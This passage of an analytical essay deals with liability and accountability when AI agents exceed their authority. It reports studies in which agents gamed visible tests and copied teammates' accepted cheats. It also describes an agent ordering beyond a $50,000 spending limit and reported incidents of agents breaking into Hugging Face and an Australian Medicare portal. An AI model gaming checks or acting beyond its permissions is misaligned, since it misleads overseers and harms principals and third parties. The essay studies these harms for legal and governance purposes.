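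Agents running on gpt-5.6-luna cheated in 7% of cases when they worked alone. In teams, 94% of those who saw that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat went on to cheat themselves, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. A later experiment varied the number of accepted cheats in the file:

| Model | No accepted cheats | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% cheated | 96% | 100% |
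| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The high figure for gpt-5.6-luna in the first column probably has to do with a sentence in the team instructions explaining that the system accepted any code that passed the visible tests. In another experiment, agents who read that sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases without having seen any cheating, and agents who didn't read it cheated in 4 of 68. Agents who copied a teammate's cheat often wrote in their reasoning that they did so because it had been accepted.

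This is another case of confusing power with permission. The automatic check let the rigged programs through, so they took effect, but the rule still forbade them. The agents took the fact that something had worked as evidence that it was allowed.

Rejecting the cheats helped only partly. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated anyway. A warning from an honest agent in the team chat worked well if the file didn't show whether the system had accepted the cheat. In that case, 20% of agents cheated, compared with 82% if the file showed that the system had accepted it.

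People are also more likely to break a rule when they see that others have broken one. Keizer, Lindenberg and Steg (2008) hung flyers on bicycles parked in an alley in Groningen. When there was graffiti on the wall next to a sign forbidding it, 69% of the cyclists dropped the flyer on the ground, compared with 33% when the wall was clean. The effect on most of the AI agents was much larger, though the numbers are not directly comparable because littering is much less serious than cheating at work.

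Claude Opus 5.5 was an exception, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. That is encouraging, but it doesn't establish that Anthropic's models are safe, since Vaid cites another 2026 study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. Gpt-5.6-luna also did worse than the older gpt-4.1, so a newer model isn't always better. A company would have to test the model it plans to use, and do so in a team.

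All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The cheating also didn't always last. In simulated networks of 256 agents, it spread from neighbour to neighbour on the first problem, but none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second. It is therefore uncertain whether purchasing agents would copy an order above the spending limit.

If they would, the manufacturer has a reason to be careful with the $80,000 order. Suppose it pays for the order to stay on good terms with the supplier, and the shared records list the order as approved. The company's other agents may then take the payment as a sign that $50,000 is not a real limit. The company could add a note that the order broke the rules, but it would still need a cap on the login. In Vaid's experiment, one line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat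 cut copying from 96% to 68%.

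## Who answers when an AI agent exceeds its authority?

Suppose the manufacturer has paid for the $80,000 order. It needed only $50,000 worth of the parts, so it sells the rest to a dealer for $21,000 and loses $9,000. The supplier has no complaint, but the manufacturer wants someone else to cover the $9,000, and its directors want to know who was at fault for the order.

After a loss like this, one party may be bound by the act, another may have to pay for the harm, and a third may deserve the blame. The order binds the manufacturer because the law treats the order as the manufacturer's own. A procurement platform that ran the AI agent might have to pay the $9,000 because it promised in its contract to enforce spending limits. The person to blame might be an engineer who switched the limit off to stop a stream of error messages and told nobody.

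Sometimes one of the three questions has no answer. An AI agent that breaks into a computer harms the computer's owner without binding anyone to a contract. A company that stores explosives may have to pay for a blast that no care would have prevented, even though nobody is to blame.

### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that learn can leave nobody to blame for what they do. He called this the responsibility gap. The argument runs roughly like this:

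1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they could foresee and control its behaviour.
2. Nobody can fully foresee or control the behaviour of a machine that learns.
3. The machine cannot be morally responsible either.
4. Therefore nobody is responsible for some of what such machines do.

Many of today's AI agents run on models that stop learning before deployment. The second premise still describes them fairly well, because a fixed model can respond to a new situation in a way nobody predicted.

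The first premise is too strict. Someone who keeps a tiger can foresee that it may bite somebody, though not which neighbour, and she chose to keep it. Likewise, the manufacturer could have predicted that software with a login that had no spending limit might overspend, even though it could not have predicted this particular order.

In a broader reply, the philosopher Deborah Johnson argued in 2015 that whether a responsibility gap opens depends on how people choose to assign responsibility, not on how complex the technology is. On this view, if nobody at the manufacturer has the job of setting a spending cap, nobody has failed at that job when the agent overspends. The company can close the gap by giving the job to a named manager.

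This is convincing about duties and money, but less so about blame. Suppose the manager set the cap, the platform tested it, the developer warned of every known fault, and the agent still got around it. A court could make one of them pay, but blaming any of them would be unfair. The same is true when the brakes fail on a well-maintained lorry, though such cases may be more common with systems that nobody fully understands.

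Assigning duties can also go wrong by leaving a person to take the blame for a system she barely controlled. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone." The manager who is formally responsible for the agent therefore also needs the power to set its cap and to stop it.

### Three kinds of deployment

In the abstract that Marginal Revolution reproduces, Rajagopalan sorts AI agents by who built and deployed them. Sometimes one firm does both. In other cases, the developer and the deployer are separate but known, as when a manufacturer uses a platform's agent that runs on an AI company's model. And sometimes nobody can identify either, for example because someone downloaded an open model, ran it on rented servers and disappeared.

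She tests five legal doctrines against these cases and finds that all five fail in the last one, because no responsible party is there. Some also have trouble earlier:

| Doctrine | One firm builds and deploys | Developer and deployer separate but known | Neither identifiable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency law: a principal answers for its agent's wrongs | Software is not a legal agent, so a court has to treat the act as the firm's own | The same, and each firm can say the software was acting for the other | No principal |
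| Product liability: sellers answer for defective products | Fits badly if the firm used the software itself and sold nothing | Fits best, but rarely covers purely financial loss | No seller |
| Enterprise liability: a business bears the losses its activity typically causes | Fits well | Unclear which of the two businesses | No business |
| Negligence: whoever failed to take reasonable care pays | The victim must prove what a careful firm would have done | The same, and the court has to divide the fault | Nobody to sue |
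| Strict liability: whoever carries on a dangerous activity pays, however careful | Works if the law covers the activity | Works if the law names one of them | Nobody to name |

Agency law has a weakness even in the simplest case. An employer's liability for an employee depends on the employee having done something wrong, and an AI agent that owes no duties cannot breach one. According to The Regulatory Review, Cullen O'Keefe and several coauthors propose imposing legal duties directly on AI agents, without necessarily making them legal persons. Their aim is to get AI agents to obey the law, but if an agent breached such a duty, a court could also hold its deployer liable.

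Courts can also consider whether the deployer itself was at fault. In *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, Gabison and Xian (2025) discuss two such faults in American law. A company is liable for negligent selection if it chose an agent without reasonable checks, and for negligent supervision if it failed to watch the agent properly. They think supervision is the more likely ground when an AI agent has picked other AI agents for parts of the job. Neither ground requires software to have duties, so both seem better suited to AI agents than an employer's liability for its staff.

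Product liability lets a victim claim against any firm in the supply chain, usually without proving carelessness. The product must have a defect in its design, manufacture or warnings. Maarten Herbosch, a legal scholar at KU Leuven, would treat flawed training data as a manufacturing defect. Victims would then not have to prove that the developer was careless, but they would still have to connect the data to the harm.

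The manufacturer could not recover its $9,000 through product liability. In America, product liability mainly covers injuries and damage to other property, not money lost on a bad deal. A revised EU directive expressly covers software and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, but it compensates only individuals, not companies. The manufacturer would have to rely on its contract with the platform, and that contract may limit what the platform owes.

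Gabison and Xian would leave much of the division of liability to contracts, once legislators and courts have made clear who is liable by default. That suits a manufacturer and a platform, which can negotiate a price for the risk, but it doesn't help a stranger whose computer an AI agent breaks into, because the stranger has no contract with anyone involved.

When an AI agent harms a stranger, a common proposal is to put liability on whoever could have avoided the harm at the lowest cost. Gabison and Xian report the argument that this is the AI provider, since users often can't detect or repair a defect. That is plausible when a model invents facts, but wrong when an agent exceeds a spending limit, because the deployer can enforce the limit with a payment card and the provider may not know it exists. A single rule for all harms by AI agents would therefore often put liability on the wrong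 firm.

When the developer and deployer are both unknown, a court may also be unable to identify which AI system did the harm. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) point out that AI systems have no bodies and can copy themselves, split and merge, and that what looks like one agent is often several instances running on different models. A compensation fund could still pay the victims, but it could not stop the agent from doing the same thing again. British motor insurers have long financed such a fund for people injured by untraced drivers.

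### Drift, tools and joint planning

Even when a court knows every party, it still needs a way to divide the loss. In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) proposes sorting each harmful step by how it relates to what the human wanted.

In pure tool use, the human controls every step, as with a calculator. In joint planning, the human sets a goal and the AI agent chooses the means, or the AI system recommends something and the human carries it out. In autonomous drift, the agent pursues a goal that nobody gave it. Yao would have courts read the agent's log and ask four questions:

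1. Did a human set an overall goal?
2. Does a chain of recorded steps connect that goal to the harmful one?
3. Was the harmful step within the permissions the agent had?
4. Did the agent take a high-risk step, such as an irreversible or legally binding one, without asking for confirmation?

One of Yao's examples resembles the parts order. Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed that he would pay 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000, for a sponsorship. He couldn't pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

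Although Heyneman had not authorised the sponsorship, Yao classifies it as joint planning because it was a way of getting into Davos. The $80,000 order is also joint planning, because it was for parts, which the agent was supposed to buy.

For such cases Yao borrows the rule on independent contractors. A customer who tells a builder what she wants but leaves the methods to him is generally not liable if those methods injure someone. Yao concludes that liability for an AI agent's risky methods should fall on the developer or deployer that failed to build in a spending cap or a request for confirmation. A user who knowingly gave the agent a free hand would bear some of the fault.

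The comparison has problems. When the customer is not liable for the builder, the victim can still sue the builder, but no one can sue the AI agent. Making the developer pay is therefore a separate choice that needs its own justification. The contractor rule also concerns injuries, so it doesn't settle whether the manufacturer owes the supplier the price. And it might reward users for giving vague instructions, since an agent looks more like a contractor when the user controls less of its work.

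Gabison and Xian assume the opposite, that the principal has enough control over the AI agent to be liable as an employer would be. That assumption seems more realistic for the manufacturer, which can restrict its agent, monitor it and switch it off at any moment, than for a consumer like Heyneman, who could use only the controls his provider offered.

For drift, Yao draws on the old rule that an employer is not liable for an accident that happens while an employee is off on a "frolic", such as taking the company van to the seaside. In Yao's example, a companion chatbot begins to encourage self-harm although the user never asked for this. In that case, the user is not liable, and the developer is strictly liable for a defective design.

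All this depends on the logs, which the developer or deployer usually controls. Yao would therefore let courts draw inferences against a company whose logs are missing or selective. Without such a rule, a company could reduce its liability by recording less.

### The Hugging Face break-in

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face involved the simplest kind of deployment, because OpenAI had both built and deployed the agents. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. OpenAI learned of it days later, from Hugging Face.

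OpenAI has had to answer mainly to state governments. A coalition of state attorneys general asked it to stop the testing that led to the breach until it could show the testing was safe, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed the company in September and sued it in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November.

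The suit alleges public nuisance, which covers conduct that endangers the public at large, and a violation of California's Unfair Competition Law, for misleading users and the public about the company's testing. Both claims concern OpenAI's own conduct, so the state does not have to prove that an AI agent intended anything or that it was OpenAI's legal agent. This avoids the problem of intention that arises under the federal hacking statute.

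OpenAI also cannot defend itself by arguing that its agents acted on their own, because California's AB 316 rules out that defence for anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system, as Yao explains. OpenAI can still argue that it could not have foreseen the attack. To counter this, Bonta alleges in the complaint that the company used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous, and ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, according to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026).

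The complaint also alleges that OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. If OpenAI knew of many of these incidents before July, it would be hard to call another one unforeseeable. But it discovered some of them much later, and any it didn't know about before July don't count against it.

OpenAI's spokesman replied that the suit singles the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, as Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. He added that OpenAI had since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. Bonta may have been unfair to single out OpenAI, but that is a poor defence, because OpenAI could foresee a danger that every major lab had identified.

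In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), California Attorney General Bonta objects to the public bearing the cost of protecting itself from OpenAI's experiments. He wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, give up profits, restore money that people and organisations lost, and pay a penalty of $2,500 per violation. If each of 80 incidents were one violation, the penalty would be $200,000, a negligible amount for OpenAI. Californian courts have sometimes counted violations by the number of people misled instead, and if that were a million people, the penalty would be $2.5 billion.

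Hugging Face might receive little of this money. Penalties go to public bodies, and Californian courts generally limit restitution under this law to what the defendant took from the victim. Hugging Face's main loss was presumably the cost of investigating and repairing its systems, and OpenAI received none of that money. Hugging Face would probably have to bring its own claim to recover that cost, most likely for negligence. A product liability claim would fit badly because the agents ran on test versions that OpenAI had not sold to anyone.

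### The Medicare portal

In the second case, an internal OpenAI agent that was supposed to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 19 June 2026, Australian time. It retrieved both public and non-public data. Medicare manages health data for more than 27 million people, according to VicNews' *An OpenAI agent hacked Medicare. Will anyone be held responsible?* (2026). SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said nobody believed the agent had accessed personal information.

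Under Yao's test, this was joint planning rather than drift, because obtaining spending data was a means to the agent's goal, even though no official would have approved of the method. The label makes no practical difference here because OpenAI was the developer, deployer and user. It would matter a great deal if a hospital had given the same task to an agent it rented from OpenAI.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from documents released to parliament:

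- By 12 August, OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach, after reviewing billions of past runs.
- On 10 September, the company emailed an address that the responsible agency, Services Australia, keeps for tip-offs from the public.
- The agency's staff first saw the email about 36 hours later.
- The prime minister's office heard of the breach nine days after the email.

On 6 October OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary committee. He said staff had thought of the breach as a technical matter, and conceded that it would have been better to tell government officials directly (White, *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*). The government set up a taskforce and a rapid review, and plans AI safety legislation for 2027.

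So OpenAI answered to parliament before any court had decided what it owed. Some experts want the company charged, as the title of Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026) indicates. Australia's Criminal Code makes it an offence to intentionally cause access to restricted data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. It seems unlikely that anyone at OpenAI intended this access, but the Code also lets a court attribute intention to a company whose culture encouraged or tolerated the offence. To rely on that provision, a prosecutor would have to investigate how OpenAI ran its tests, much as Bonta has done, and prove the case beyond reasonable doubt.

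Australia's privacy commissioner, Carly Kind, thinks AI companies that call for new rules may not realise how far existing ones already apply to them. She is probably right about security and privacy. But the most obvious failure in this case was the delay, and the new legislation could easily set a short, fixed deadline for telling the government.

### A mandate that others can check

These cases are about blame after the event, but a business can avoid many smaller disputes if the other side can check an AI agent's authority before accepting its order. When the agent ordered $80,000 worth of parts, the supplier could not see the instruction that contained the $50,000 limit.

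The manufacturer could instead issue a mandate, a digital document that names the principal, the AI agent, the limit and the expiry date. The manufacturer signs it with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and the check fails if even one digit of the document has been changed.

AI agents often pass work to other AI agents, so the mandate has to work along a chain. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, describe a system in which each delegation must be narrower than the one before it, a property that engineers call attenuation. Delegations can also carry conditions, such as expiring after ten seconds. Suppose the manufacturer's purchasing agent hands the valves to a specialist agent:

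| Signed by | Who may order | Limit | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer | The purchasing agent | $50,000 | 31 March |
| The purchasing agent | The valve agent | $20,000 | 15 March |

When an order arrives from the valve agent with both documents attached, the supplier's software can run these checks:

1. Both signatures are genuine, and so is the valve agent's own signature on the order.
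2. The second document grants no more money or time than the first.
3. The order is for no more than $20,000 and arrived by 15 March.
4. The manufacturer has not cancelled either document.

An $80,000 order from the purchasing agent would fail because it exceeds the agent's $50,000 limit. If the purchasing agent tried to give the valve agent authority to spend $80,000, that would fail too, because an agent cannot pass on more authority than it received. The supplier would learn of either failure in less than a second, before packing anything.

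A supplier that accepted the order anyway would have a weaker claim under the rules on apparent authority and article 8 of the UNCITRAL Model Law, because it had seen the limit. The mandate also protects the supplier, since the manufacturer would have trouble disowning a $45,000 order that passed every check. The same figure would limit the agent's permission, its power and what the supplier's system lets it do.

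Ibrahim and Li also want each AI agent to have its own identity and never impersonate its user. In the original example, the agent used the manufacturer's login, so the supplier could not tell the agent's orders from a purchasing manager's.

Google announced a similar system for shopping, the Agent Payments Protocol, in September 2025. A customer can sign an "intent mandate" that sets conditions for purchases an AI agent makes while she is away. If she is present, she signs a "cart mandate" for the exact goods and price. Banks and card networks receive a separate "payment mandate" showing that an AI agent was involved. A shop would then need a mandate covering forty pairs of running shoes to charge her for them.

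Payment mandates do not specify which law governs a sale or who decides disputes about it. The American Arbitration Association's Legal Context Protocol is meant to give AI agents this kind of legal information in a form software can use. That could help when two agents meet for the first time on the open web and their owners have never agreed on terms. Someone would still have to decide whether an owner who never saw the terms had accepted them.

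Legislators may make some of this compulsory. The Regulatory Review describes Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act of 2026, a bill that would require AI agents to work under documented, limited and revocable authorisation from their users and to keep records of what they do. The bill would apply to consumer agents, so a manufacturer would still have to arrange its own mandates.

### From registration to suspension

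A mandate helps only if somebody real stands behind the signature. Rajagopalan proposes six layers of regulation to make sure of this, which she assembles from the rules for aircraft, ships, drones, driverless cars and motor carriers. For a purchasing agent, they might work like this:

| Layer | Possible rule for a purchasing agent |
|---|---|
| Registration | The manufacturer enters the agent in a public register |
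| Identification | Every order carries the agent's registration number |
| Verification | The supplier can check that the number is genuine and belongs to this agent |
| Financial responsibility | The manufacturer proves that it has insurance or a deposit |
| Lifecycle traceability | The register records each change of model, owner or operator |
| Suspension | A regulator can bar the agent from trading |

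The fourth layer has the same purpose as the capital requirements for Delaware's AI-managed companies, but it doesn't require a new kind of company. Such a rule already applies to American trucking companies, which must generally carry at least $750,000 of liability insurance.

Verification is harder for software than for a lorry. In *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) warn that someone could register a well-behaved agent, let it earn a good reputation and then secretly replace the model. They propose tying an agent's identity to a fingerprint of its model, a record of its usual behaviour and a responsible human who cannot later deny having delegated the task. The behavioural record might catch a secret replacement, but it might also raise false alarms whenever a company updates its model for good reasons.

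People who want to hide will not register their agents. But shops, banks and hosting companies could refuse to deal with unregistered agents, as an airport can turn away an aircraft without papers, and they wouldn't need to find an agent's owner to do so. This would make it difficult for an untraceable agent to trade or pay for its servers. It would do much less against break-ins, because an intruder doesn't need its victim's agreement.

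Werbach's *Agents, Inc* proposes encouraging owners to register by offering them limited liability, which courts could withdraw in cases of abuse. More owners might then register, but the people their agents harmed would depend on compulsory insurance. AI Frontiers also proposes registration, along with public reports on how agents behave after deployment. These reports could help insurers set premiums.

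### What the records cannot prove

A valid signature proves only that somebody used the manufacturer's key, not that this person had a right to the key or had read and understood the mandate. A thief with the key could issue a mandate for $5 million that would pass every check.

Orders that are each valid can also break the rules together. If the $50,000 is meant as a total, the purchasing agent could send a $40,000 order to each of two suppliers. Both would see a valid mandate, and the manufacturer would again have spent $80,000. To prevent this, the suppliers need a shared record of what the agent has already spent, or the manufacturer needs a payment card that tracks the total. *Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026) makes the same point about an employee who may draft payments and may approve them, but must not do both for the same payment. Checking each step separately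 would miss the violation.

An order within the limit may still be a bad one. Armesto and Kolb use "authorized" to mean only that an action complies with the institution's stated policy, which may be unwise or unfair. A mandate, like a spending cap, doesn't stop an agent from buying the wrong valves or favouring a supplier that pays commission. The manufacturer could add "at a reasonable price" to the mandate, but the supplier's software can't easily test that, and the supplier doesn't want to.

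Logs can show that the agent read the instruction about $50,000 at 10:02 and placed the order at 10:05, but they are less reliable evidence of why it placed the order. The reason hardly affects the supplier's claim to the price. It matters more when the manufacturer and the platform argue over the $9,000, because a misread instruction suggests a fault in the model, while one that the platform's software never passed on suggests a fault in the platform.
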